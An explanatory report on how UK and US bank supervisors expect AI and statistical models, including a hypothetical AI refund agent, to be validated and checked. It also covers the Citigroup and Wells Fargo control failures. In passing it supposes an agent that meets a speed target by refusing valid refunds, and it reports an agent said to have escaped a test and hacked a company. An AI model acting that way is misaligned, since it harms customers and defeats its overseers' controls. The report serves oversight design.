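Principle 4 of SS1/23 concerns validation, the critical examination of whether a model is suitable for its intended use. The validation function should be independent of the development process and of the model's owners. The PRA expects validators, developers and owners to have separate reporting lines at firms with approval for internal capital models, which are the only firms SS1/23 formally covers.

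Besides suitable reporting lines, the PRA expects validators to have technical expertise, familiarity with the business that uses the model, access to the board or its committees, and incentives to report problems promptly. The PRA thus combines the two US approaches to independence, Appendix D's focus on who oversees whom and SR 26-2's focus on the quality of the challenge. SS1/23 does not explicitly assign validation to the second line, but a bank would find it hard to meet these conditions with a team inside the disputes department.

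The validators review every component of the model, including its inputs, calculations and outputs. They assess whether the data behind it are relevant and complete, and run further tests where needed to find the model's limitations. How often they repeat the review depends on the model's tier, a rating of how material and complex it is. If another company supplies the model, as is likely with the language model in a refund agent, the bank should make sure that the vendor's validation meets the bank's own standards. It should also validate its own use of the product and analyze the results with its own data.

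Monitoring means continuing to measure how a model performs once it is in use. The PRA allows the people being checked to be much more involved in this work.

| Task | Who does it | What independence the PRA expects |
|---|---|---|
| Testing during development | Developers | None, but validators later examine the evidence |
| Validation and revalidation | The validation function | Independence from the development process and from model owners |
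| Ongoing monitoring | Owners, users or developers may do it | None for the monitoring work itself |
| Review of monitoring reports | The PRA names no team | The review must be independent |
| Assessment of the whole framework | Internal audit | Audit verifies independently and reports to the board |

A second passage in SS1/23 makes users, owners and validators jointly responsible for monitoring and leaves out developers. The two passages are compatible if developers may do the monitoring but do not share responsibility for it. Validators also have to consider whether the monitoring is adequate. That makes them the obvious people to review the reports, although a bank could choose another independent team.

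So the disputes team may measure its own agent's performance, provided that someone independent reviews the report. How much protection this gives depends on what the reviewer sees. Under SS1/23, developers outline the tests that will become the monitoring pack, and the thresholds for acceptable performance come from criteria used during development. If the engineers choose to monitor duplicate credits, wrong amounts and processing time, an independent reviewer could confirm every figure in the report and still learn nothing about wrongful refusals. To find them, she would have to ask what the pack leaves out or select some cases herself. Validators can do this because they have the power to run additional tests, but the PRA does not specify that an independent reviewer should draw a separate sample.

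Internal audit periodically assesses whether the framework works at each stage of a model's life and whether staff follow the bank's policies. The PRA expects auditors to verify independently that validation is adequate for the level of risk and that validators have the necessary skills, standing and incentives. It does not tell auditors to repeat the validation, though an auditor could choose to reperform some tests if she thinks that is the best way to judge the validators.

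### What the PRA told 21 firms in October 2025

On 20 and 22 October 2025, the PRA met chief risk officers to discuss how SS1/23 applies to AI and machine learning, with 21 firms taking part across the two sessions (PRA, 2025). The slides, published as *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), set out the PRA's current thinking and do not amend SS1/23. They do not discuss agents, but three of the concerns they raise are relevant to who checks an agent and with what evidence.

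The PRA found firms whose inventories contradicted their own policies on tiering. For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium in complexity while the inventory lists AI models as low. A model's tier affects how often and how thoroughly validators examine it. The PRA also warned that a technique may look unimportant in each place a bank uses it but be material in total. If a bank runs the same refund agent in credit cards, current accounts and mortgages, three low ratings could hide a large common risk. Validators are supposed to reassess tiers independently, so if a disputes team rates its own agent too low, that rating should not be final.

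The data that validators use is another problem. Developers commonly split one collection of data in two, train a model on the larger part and test it on the rest. The PRA pointed out that if the whole collection is unrepresentative, the test may not detect a failure to generalize, because both parts come from the same source. It added that firms often test models on clean data and then use them in noisier or hostile conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic.

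Suppose the engineers collect 10,000 past disputes from the ledger's list of posted credits, use 8,000 to adjust the agent's instructions and give the other 2,000 to the validators. Neither group includes a refusal. If the agent regularly refuses valid claims, the validators can't discover this from their 2,000 cases, however careful they are. Their reporting line would satisfy the PRA, but their test would miss the same errors as the engineers' own. They could reduce the problem by drawing a new set from the customers' original requests, which include the ones the bank refused.

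The PRA also worried about how often firms monitor their models. Firms said that the frequency depended on a model's tier, but their policies broadly set no numerical limits. The PRA thought that six months between reports may be too long for an AI model that recalibrates itself as new data arrive. The refund agent would take 600,000 actions in that time. The PRA suggested numerical triggers for revalidation, fallback models approved in advance and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. It also suggested tracking small changes so that they do not add up to a different model without anyone's approval. That advice suits an agent because engineers may revise its instructions many times without any single revision looking significant.

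### What the Bank of England said about agents in 2026

Supervisors and banks began to discuss agents more directly in late 2025. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, held three further roundtables, with UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants argued that traditional model validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agentic systems spread. Validators have usually tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is much harder with a large language model. These participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limiting what the whole system does. They also thought that agents challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop.

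A shift toward outcomes would make it more important who samples an agent's work, because studying the model itself would provide less assurance. Participants at the same roundtables reported that second-line risk functions remained cautious about AI and might be delaying its use, but disagreed about whether this caution was excessive. They named a shortage of AI skills as one cause. A second line without those skills may be slow to approve an agent and poor at finding its errors.

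Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. This helps show what firms want, but they have an interest in avoiding new rules. In a letter to three government ministers on 1 April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, and Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, said they intended to build on SS1/23 during the year and repeat the roundtables, and noted that AI was among the PRA's supervisory priorities (Breeden and Woods, 2026). On the same day, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

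By the summer, Breeden was less confident in the existing framework. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she told a central banking conference on 30 June, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. She added that relying on a person to check every action was unlikely to be realistic. CNA described the speech as a potential change of approach, since the Bank had for years considered existing rules sufficient. The measures CNA reported, such as switches to halt trading across a market, concern threats to the financial system more than the quality of one bank's refunds.

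Agents that act alone still seem to be a minority. In a survey the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents. Most used them to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These results describe only the participating firms, but they suggest that the refund agent, which decides and pays without a person, is ahead of common practice.

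### From the model to the individual refund

SS1/23 covers an agent's language model and, on the broad reading, the system that turns the model's output into a credit. The PRA also expects documented controls over fixed limits and restrictions on a model's use when it performs badly. If monitoring showed a sharp rise in wrong credits, the bank might lower the agent's limit from $500 to $100 or send all its decisions to employees until the engineers found the cause.

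All of this concerns performance across many cases. If the bank sets a threshold of 2% for wrong decisions, an agent with a 1% error rate passes, even if it makes 1,000 wrong decisions a month. SS1/23 does not specify who approves a $900 credit, who corrects the wrong decisions, or how many completed refunds each line should sample. A bank could leave all review of individual refunds to the disputes team without breaching Principle 4, as long as it validated the agent independently and somebody independent reviewed the monitoring reports.

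Treating an agent like a conventional model is also difficult because later events may not reveal its mistakes. When a bank predicts that a borrower will repay, it eventually sees whether the borrower did, and that evidence does not depend on the opinion of the team that made the loan. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may give up, and the case then looks the same in the bank's records as a correct refusal. To measure the agent's accuracy, somebody has to decide the case again.

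If the disputes team makes those second decisions, the error rate in the monitoring report depends on its judgment. Suppose the team misunderstands a card network's deadline for disputes and has written that mistake into the agent's instructions. Its reviewers will mark the resulting refusals as correct, and an independent reader of the report will see a low error rate. The independent review that the PRA expects would be more useful if the reviewer also reperformed some of the underlying cases, including refusals, from the original records. SS1/23 allows this, though not explicitly.

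The Rulebook and the Senior Managers Regime partly fill the gap because they apply to the bank's activities whether or not a model is involved. Compliance has to monitor whether the bank meets its obligations when it handles disputes, and a senior manager has to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. These duties also apply to banks outside the scope of SS1/23. They give compliance good grounds to test completed refunds itself, but the bank still chooses the method and sample size.

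The UK is firmer than the US on the model inside an agent, because SS1/23 does not exclude generative or agentic AI, whereas SR 26-2 excludes both. But SS1/23 has a narrower formal reach, because it applies only to banks with approval to use internal capital models. Neither country's supervisors specify which line should check an individual refund.

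## What the FSB and the FCA ask of firms that use AI agents

US and UK supervisors wrote their guidance on models mainly for statistical models, but two bodies published advice in October 2026 that covers agents directly. The FSB issued the final version of its sound practices on 15 October, and the FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. A bank can learn a good deal from these documents about when to check an agent, but much less about which line should do it.

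### Advice without new rules

Under the FSB's charter, its decisions create no legal rights or obligations. In the June draft, the FSB called its 12 practices a "menu" and said they were not meant to set an international standard, though it strongly encouraged boards to refer to them. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will still influence supervisors because they bring together what major financial regulators already expect. A bank that lets its agent act without any approval conditions therefore breaks no FSB rule, but its own supervisor may ask it to explain that decision.

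The FCA's publication stems from a recommendation by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA collected its examples from supervision, talks with firms and consumer bodies, and programs in which firms try out AI with the regulator's help. It describes the examples as "illustrative, non-exhaustive". The FCA proposes no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones to AI, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) explains.

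Those existing rules are binding, and they include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. If a UK bank's AI refund agent kept refusing valid claims, the FCA could probably act under the Duty, whether or not its October examples are binding.

### When a person must approve

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between June and October. CNA reports that the FSB cited comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

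| Subject | June draft | October final text |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Firms require it for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set value | Firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek it |
| Intensity of oversight | Depends on materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability | Depends on the same factors, and more intensive oversight is critical for higher-risk uses |
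| Comparison with staff | Firms can consider treating agents as "synthetic employees" | Firms recognize that agents do not reason like humans |

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that stops the agent until a person approves the action. The draft's example was an amount of money, as Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported. A risk-based trigger can also use other facts. For a refund, these might include whether the customer opened the account last week or changed its phone number yesterday.

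Like the $500 limit, a trigger is safer in software outside the agent. If the bank instead tells the agent to ask for approval when a case looks unusual, the agent decides which cases a person sees, and it may not recognize the ones it misunderstands. The agent should also not have permission to change the software that holds its triggers, since policymakers worry about systems that get around safeguards. CNA mentions that an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

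Triggers also let most actions through by design. If they stop 2% of the refund agent's 100,000 monthly actions, employees review 2,000 proposals and nobody checks the other 98,000 actions. By testing only the approvals, compliance would learn how well employees review proposals, but nothing about those 98,000 actions. The bank needs to sample them as well, partly to check whether the triggers are in the right places.

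### How much oversight and testing

The FSB scales its advice to the firm and the use. A large, complex and highly connected bank may need more robust practices than a small one, especially where AI supports a critical function. Within a bank, a less material or simpler use may need only some of the practices, or a modified version. The bank should assess materiality and risk at the start and again later, so it would have to reconsider the refund agent's rating if, for example, it raised the agent's limit from $500 to $2,000.

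The factors can support different levels of oversight for the same agent. A wrong $40 credit is a small error, which suggests light oversight, but the agent makes many decisions and acts on most of them alone, which suggests closer oversight. The draft's summary of the practice lists the five factors without weights, so two careful assessors could rate the same agent differently. It also doesn't specify who should do the rating, whereas the PRA expects validators to reassess a model's rating independently.

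The FSB suggests that firms choose AI whose workings are easier to explain where that is appropriate and feasible, or else consider compensating controls. Compensating controls are more realistic for the refund agent. A language model can write a reason for every refusal, but that reason may not reflect how it reached the decision. The bank could compensate with a larger sample or a lower limit, and have reviewers work from the card records instead of the agent's explanation.

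The FSB also asks firms to assess, test and continually monitor performance in proportion to materiality and risk. The October text keeps this request, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report. Testing shows how an agent performs before launch, while monitoring shows how it performs in use. The difference matters particularly when engineers keep changing the agent. For example, if they add a tool in March that lets it read customers' emails, the test results from February don't cover the system that is now running.

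The FSB says that data used for tests should be complete and accurate. A list of posted credits would be incomplete because it leaves out refusals.

### Why an agent is not a synthetic employee

In June the FSB suggested that firms could adapt their human resources controls to AI agents, treating them as "synthetic employees". Khaleej Times reported this as something firms "can also consider", so it was a milder suggestion than later accounts of its removal imply. Extending these controls to software would be convenient, because banks already give staff logins with restricted access, set approval limits by seniority and check a few of each person's cases.

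Some of these controls also work well on AI agents. A restricted login is at least as reliable on an agent as on a clerk, and the FSB didn't rule it out by dropping the phrase. Controls that depend on how people behave are harder to apply to agents.

Suppose that before the agent took over the work, 50 clerks each handled 2,000 requests a month, and supervisors reviewed ten cases per clerk, or 500 of 100,000 decisions. If the bank counts the agent as one employee and keeps the same rule, supervisors review only ten. If one in every hundred decisions is wrong, ten randomly chosen cases have only about a 10% chance of including at least one error.

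A single mistake can also affect more requests. A clerk who misremembers the deadline for card disputes can mishandle at most their own 2,000 requests, and a colleague may notice. An agent that has the deadline wrong can mishandle every request that depends on it.

Banks also trust employees more as they gain experience. A clerk with a clean six-month record might reasonably get a higher approval limit, since the same person will be making the decisions next month. An agent's record is weaker evidence, because new tools or prompts can change its behavior. The bank would need to know which version of the agent produced the record.

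The replacement text warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A manager who tells clerks to close disputes within two days can usually assume they know not to refuse valid claims just to meet the target. An agent given the same instruction might refuse valid claims, and processing times would improve. The bank cannot discourage this by cutting the agent's bonus, as it could with a person, so it has to direct incentives at the people who set the goal and own the agent.

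### What the FCA found at firms

The FCA treats human oversight as good practice only when it is meaningful, and warns firms against making it a box-ticking exercise. National Law Review also lists trained oversight functions, ongoing monitoring and clear routes for escalating problems. Training matters for the refund agent because an employee who does not understand the dispute deadline cannot usefully approve a decision that depends on it. If a supervisor approves all 600 credits she sees in a month, someone would have to reperform some of those decisions to find out whether she is approving them without proper review.

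Poor practice often began before launch. Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them, so when risks appeared there was no clear way to challenge a decision. Others had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation and made the systems harder to audit. Some did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

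The example closest to independent checking is a firm that set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. Such a panel could ask whether a bank should let an agent refuse refunds at all. But it decides before the agent has handled any customers, so it cannot replace a test of completed refunds. Another firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and tried the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it. The consumers found it clearer. Asking people outside the firm has an advantage over asking the staff who wrote the replies, but this test did not check whether the firm had decided the complaints correctly.

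The FCA recommends testing outcomes across customers with different characteristics, including vulnerable ones. One firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability that its chatbot used to flag people who might need a human adviser. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA also warns against relying too heavily on language models to spot such signs without suitable testing and safeguards. A bank would have to sample unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones to find vulnerable customers its chatbot had missed.

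A bank cannot check an agent it does not know it has. The FCA's publication covers tools that a bank builds, buys, or receives as part of another system, and an agent inside purchased software is easy to overlook. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to map where they use AI, including through suppliers, and Skadden recommends a centralized AI inventory in response to the FSB's draft. A bank could follow these lawyers' recommendations by keeping a central register of its agents. Auditors could then sample agents from the register, but the sample would omit any unlisted agent, so they might also compare the register with the list of logins that can post credits.

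The FCA plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. According to Legal 500, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority. If a screening check blocks a wrong credit, that is a near-miss in the ordinary sense, though a single one would hardly be significant. Records of blocked actions could still help the second line, because a sudden rise in blocks might reveal a fault in the agent before any wrong payment gets through.

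According to The Paypers, the FCA also said that agentic systems require "continuous, conditional assurance". A sensible reading is that a bank should treat its approval of an agent as valid only while certain conditions hold, such as an unchanged set of tools or an error rate below a limit. An annual audit alone could not provide that, so somebody has to watch the conditions between audits and have the authority to stop the agent when one is no longer met.

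### Who should do the checking

In its summary of the 12 practices, the FSB gives roles to the board and senior management and asks firms to define clear responsibilities throughout the organization, but it does not assign any testing to the second line or internal audit. The draft goes further by calling for functional separation between testing and the teams that develop AI. Read literally, this separates testers only from developers. The disputes team could test the refund agent's work because it did not build the agent, even though it owns the agent and benefits from a low error rate. CNA does not mention this separation among the October changes.

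The FSB's triggers determine when an agent must ask a person, but here too the bank chooses whether that person is a disputes supervisor in the first line or a fraud-risk officer in the second.

The FCA concentrates on accountability. According to Mondaq, the regulator will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them, but firms can organize this in different ways. The FCA's later guidance on agents says firms should also show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates and what controls they need, both in real time and under stress. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that under this guidance, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the system.

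The example bank could answer the FCA's questions about oversight and accountability by naming the head of disputes and the executive she reports to. Both are in the first line, so the bank could give this clear answer even if nobody outside the business had ever looked at one of the agent's refunds.

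## Citigroup's mistaken payments of 2020 and 2024

A bank can follow the FSB's advice on human approval using only first-line staff. Citigroup, one of the largest US banks, required such approvals for payments its staff entered, but they failed to stop two errors. In August 2020 it accidentally wired nearly $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. In April 2024 it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Neither case involved an AI agent, but both show that several first-line approvals can miss a large error.

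### The Revlon payment of August 2020

Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders in 2016. Citibank, Citigroup's main banking subsidiary, administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, about $7.8 million. Citibank was not supposed to send the lenders any of the roughly $894 million of principal that Revlon still owed, which was not due for another three years.

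Citibank's loan-processing software, Flexcube, made the exchange awkward to enter. The New York district court's decision, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (Furman, 2021), found that the easiest way was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. This entry triggered the interest payments to every lender. Staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that kept the money inside the bank.

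Citibank required three people to review such a transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. A maker entered the payment, a checker verified it, and an approver made the final check. The maker and the checker were employees of Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, and worked only on Citibank's business. The approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default. To keep the principal inside, the user had to enter the wash account in three fields, labeled principal, front and fund. Citibank's manual explained this, but the maker, checker and approver all believed that the principal field was enough, so the maker filled in only that one. The checker saw nothing wrong, and the approver replied that the principal was going to the wash account. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. Because the warning gave no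 amount and the interest was supposed to leave, the checker had no reason to stop. Citibank sent the lenders the interest and, from its own funds, the full principal.

Staff discovered the error the next morning while reviewing the previous day's transactions. The approver first blamed a malfunction in Flexcube and told technical staff that the wash account setting wasn't working. Even after he knew where the money had gone, he still believed the entry he had approved was correct.

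The district court ruled in February 2021 that lenders who had refused to return the principal could keep it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated that ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. All ten remaining creditors then agreed to return the money, and the judge dismissed the case in December 2022, as Bloomberg (2022) reported.

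### The $81 trillion credit of April 2024

The second error began in mid-March 2024, when a control that checks for possible sanctions violations blocked four transactions, totaling $280, on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not.

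The Financial Times revealed the error in February 2025, and The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) carries its report. The sequence was as follows:

1. The payments employee entered the wrong amount.
2. A second official, assigned to check the transaction, missed the error, and the bank approved the credit for processing at the start of the next business day.
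3. About 90 minutes after the credit posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances.
4. The bank reversed the credit several hours later.

No money left Citigroup, and it told the Federal Reserve and the OCC about the incident.

CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* gives the same sequence but takes it from the Financial Times, which relied on an internal account of the event and two sources familiar with it. Citi confirmed part of the sequence to CBS News. A spokesperson said that "detective controls", meaning checks after the event, had promptly identified an input error between two Citi ledger accounts, and that the bank had reversed the entry. The statement doesn't mention the two people who missed the error or the 90 minutes.

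The spokesperson added that "preventative controls" would have stopped a payment of that size from leaving the bank. That is plausible, since the credit was some 540 times Citigroup's market value, which Lake (2025) put at about $150 billion in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. But the incident did not test those controls, because the money only moved between two internal accounts. It did show that no control blocked the same amount from posting to the bank's own ledger.

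### Why a second or third approver can add so little

Another approver helps only if she would notice something the others missed. Suppose each approver misses one ordinary error in ten, independently of the others. Three approvers would then let through about one error in 1,000. Now suppose that 20 of every 1,000 errors come from a mistaken belief that all three share. They would miss all 20, along with about one of the other 980. A fourth approver with the same belief would catch about nine in ten of the remaining ordinary errors but none of the 20.

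The Revlon error belongs to those 20. The checker and the approver each compared the entry with their own understanding of Flexcube and found that it matched. They might have looked fairly independent on an organization chart, since they worked for different companies in different countries and one was much more senior. But they had the same wrong idea of what the fields did, so their reviewer sensitivity for this error was zero.

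What went wrong with the second approval in 2024 is less clear, because the press reports do not describe what the official looked at. Recognizing that $81 trillion is too much does not require understanding a complicated program, so inattention, perhaps rubber-stamping, seems more likely than a shared belief. Anna Kooi of the accounting firm Wipfli told Lake that the error could point to gaps in training or alert thresholds, or to complacency. If inattention was the cause, a third approver with the same habits might also have missed the error.

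The two errors therefore call for somewhat different controls. A hard limit on the size of ledger entries would have stopped the $81 trillion credit without any human judgment. It would have been much less useful for the Revlon payment, because a bank that administers a $1.8 billion loan sometimes has to send lenders hundreds of millions of dollars. That payment was wrong only because the amount differed from what Revlon had asked for.

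### What other records could have revealed

In both cases, the bank had records that contradicted the entry, and some of them existed before the money moved.

| Error | Record | What a comparison would have shown | When it could have been made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon | Money received from Revlon that afternoon | About $7.8 million had come in, while about $902 million was about to go out | Before payment |
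| Revlon | Notices of early repayment | Revlon had given no notice that it would repay the principal | Before payment |
| $81 trillion credit | The four blocked transactions | They totaled $280 | Before posting |
| $81 trillion credit | The bank's account balances | The balances had changed by an impossible amount | After posting |

The first comparison would probably have been the most useful in the Revlon case. Citibank received the money for the interest at 4:54 p.m., about an hour before it sent the wires. Somebody who knew nothing about Flexcube's fields could have asked why the bank was about to pay out more than 100 times what it had received, but only if they looked at the total of the outgoing wires. The loan entry would not have helped, because staff had to enter a full repayment even when they did everything correctly.

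The second comparison is with the loan agreement, which let Revlon repay early only if it notified Citibank in writing, generally three business days ahead for a loan of this type. A rule against sending out principal before its due date without such a notice would have stopped the payment, whatever the three approvers believed about the software.

A bank does not know in advance which of its many records will contradict the next mistake, and comparing every payment with all of them would be slow. But comparing money in with money out, or a manual entry with the original instruction, is an ordinary check that does not require foreseeing the particular misunderstanding.

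The records also have to be accurate. The OCC and the Federal Reserve fined Citigroup $136 million in 2024 for failing to correct problems in risk control and data management. If a bank's account balances are often wrong for harmless reasons, the employee who watches them may ignore the discrepancy that matters. A second record adds nothing if the system copies it from the first. A report of "expected payments" built from the Flexcube entries would have matched the mistaken wires.

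### The check can stay in the first line

The staff who found the Revlon error worked in the same loan operations as those who had approved it, so noticing it did not require a new reporting line. The morning after, staff could see what had left the bank, whereas the evening before they had to predict from an entry what it would do. For the 2024 credit, the Financial Times reported that the third employee spotted the problem from account balances, but not which department that employee worked in. Operations or finance teams usually check balances, so the person may well have been in the first line too.

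Citigroup could also have assigned the third Revlon approval to a risk officer in the second line. She would have had less reason to hurry, but if she had learned Flexcube from the loan operations team and looked at the same screen, she would probably have approved the payment too. The change would then have shifted responsibility for the approval without giving the approver any more information.

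The second line can still help. Before August 2020, the loan operations team had no obvious reason to question its understanding of the wash account. Someone from outside the team could have asked it to show with a test transaction that the principal stayed inside the bank, or could have compared what staff did with the manual. Independence gives a reviewer the authority and motive to ask for other evidence, but she still has to ask for it.

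The same difference matters when a person approves the refund agent's larger credits. One supervisor who opens the card records may find more errors than two who read only the agent's summary. After the credits post, the bank could also have its disputes team reconcile them with other records.

### What two errors cannot show

Defenders of approvals can reply that these cases became public because the approvals failed, and that newspapers don't report the payments a checker sends back after noticing an extra zero. Andrew Latham, a financial planner, told Lake that errors of this size are incredibly rare among the millions of transactions that large banks process each day. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) describes a lawyer's count of five mistaken wires, each for hundreds of millions of dollars, that had become public since 2014.

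This reply is correct about frequency. Nobody can work out from the two cases what share of errors Citigroup's approvers catch, because that requires knowing how many wrong payments they sent back and how many they let through. Only Citigroup has the first number, and it may not fully know the second. A bank would be foolish to abolish approvals because of these two cases.

Public counts also miss "near misses", in which a bank processes the wrong amount but gets the money back. Banks do not have to report these errors to regulators, so no complete figures exist for the industry. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report that the Financial Times saw. Each of these errors had passed whatever checks came before processing. Former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that near misses above $1 billion were unusual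 at US banks, so Citigroup may not be typical.

In the same month as the $81 trillion credit, a Citigroup wealth-management employee nearly moved about $6 billion to a customer's account by pasting an account number into the field for the dollar amount, according to Gillespie (2025) in *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*. The bank noticed on the next business day. FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error* reports that the bank has since set up a companywide tool to help vet large, anomalous payments. Such a tool can compare a payment with what is normal for the account, which another person looking at the same form might not know.

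The cases cannot show how often approvals fail, but they do show one way that several approvals can fail together. Even without a failure rate, a bank considering a third approver can ask what that person will look at that the first two do not.

### When a later check is too late

The other objection is that the next-day review did not prevent the Revlon loss, because the money was already in the lenders' accounts when staff noticed the error. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Citibank needed more than two years to settle the matter.

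A bank deciding whether a check can wait until the morning after a payment cannot count on the recipient to return money sent by mistake. A trade group for the loan market told the appeal court that participants routinely return incorrect payments, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. But the lenders who refused to return the money had unusual reasons. Revlon's finances were so weak that parts of the loan were selling for 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, and the mistake had repaid the lenders in full. Most of those who refused were also in a dispute with Revlon and Citibank over an earlier deal, and had authorized a lawsuit against both before the wires went out.

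As with the refund agent's credits, the objection is strongest where the bank cannot undo the payment. In 2024, the third employee was also late, by 90 minutes, but the bank could reverse the entry because it still controlled both accounts. The Revlon wires had to be compared with other records before payment for the check to be of much use.

Adding such checks before every payment would have a drawback, as the $280 case illustrates. A sanctions check delayed a payment that the bank then cleared, and the delay led staff to use the unfamiliar backup screen where the error occurred. If a new check stops many good payments, employees will need a way to release them by hand, and the bank will have to check those releases too.

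## Wells Fargo and JPMorgan: business units that monitored themselves

Three people at Citigroup reviewed the Revlon payment and approved it, but reviewers at Wells Fargo never saw most of the misconduct there because the business under review chose which cases they saw. Employees of Wells Fargo's Community Bank, a retail business with more than 6,000 branches, opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not requested. In JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading loss, a control group inside the trading unit did check the traders' prices, but the traders could influence the check.

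The evidence on Wells Fargo comes mainly from investigations by its board and its supervisor, the OCC. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) drew on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. In January 2020 the OCC set out its allegations against five former executives in a *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*. Two of them settled, and in January 2025 the OCC decided the cases of the other three, with findings made after a 38-day hearing. All three later settled on much better terms.

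### How sales goals led to fake accounts

Wells Fargo wanted to sell at least eight products to every customer. Its Community Bank raised its sales goals every year from 2002 until 2013, according to the OCC. It based each year's goals on the previous year's sales. Those sales included products that customers never asked for, so cheating in one year made the next year's goals harder to meet honestly. Managers could follow each employee's sales in real time. Between 2011 and the third quarter of 2016, the bank dismissed about 8,520 people over their sales performance.

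Some employees reached their goals through what the bank called simulated funding. An employee might open a savings account without asking the customer, move $50 into it from the customer's checking account, and move the money back the next day. The new account then looked as if the customer had funded it. Other employees ordered debit cards or turned on online bill payment without permission.

The bank's systems did not require evidence that the customer had agreed, so no pre-execution check stopped employees from acting without consent. The bank could find out afterwards only if a customer noticed, a colleague reported it, or somebody searched the data.

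### Where the risk officer sat

Claudia Russ Anderson was the Community Bank's group risk officer from 2004 to August 2016. She led risk management in the first line and reported to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank. From the fall of 2013 she had a secondary reporting line to the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin. In January 2012 she took over the Sales and Service Conduct Oversight Team, which handled allegations of sales misconduct and looked for signs of it in the bank's data.

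She was responsible for the Community Bank's controls, which is first-line work. But the bank's policies also required her to challenge the business and give Loughlin independent assessments of its pay plans, which is closer to second-line work. Because she reported to Tolstedt, she would not have met Appendix D's conditions for independent risk management. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) in her case found that she never gave Loughlin the assessments of the pay plans.

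The oversight team's place in the first line was not itself a problem, but the bank had few other ways to find misconduct. The OCC's notice describes the team's data searches as the bank's only tool for actively finding it. If the team did not look for something, the bank had to wait for a complaint.

### What the monitoring looked for

These searches, which the bank called proactive monitoring, began in 2012 or 2013 and focused on simulated funding and changes to customers' phone numbers. False numbers also made the team's later checks harder, because those checks depended on reaching customers. The searches did not cover unauthorized debit and credit cards, or online services that employees had switched on without asking customers, so they could not identify employees who cheated only in those ways.

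To find simulated funding, the team looked for new accounts that received a single transfer from an existing account, returned the money within a day and then showed no activity. It then used a cut-off, which changed twice, to decide which employees to review.

| Period | Employees selected for review | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Those with at least 50 suspicious accounts from March to July, or with at least ten a month in four of those months, if these made up 10% of their checking and savings sales | 38 in November |
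| December 2013 to July 2014 | None, because the Community Bank paused the monitoring | 0 |
| July 2014 to March 2015 | The top 0.01% by suspicious activity | 3 or 4 a month |
| April 2015 to September 2016 | The top 0.05% by suspicious activity | 15 to 18 a month |

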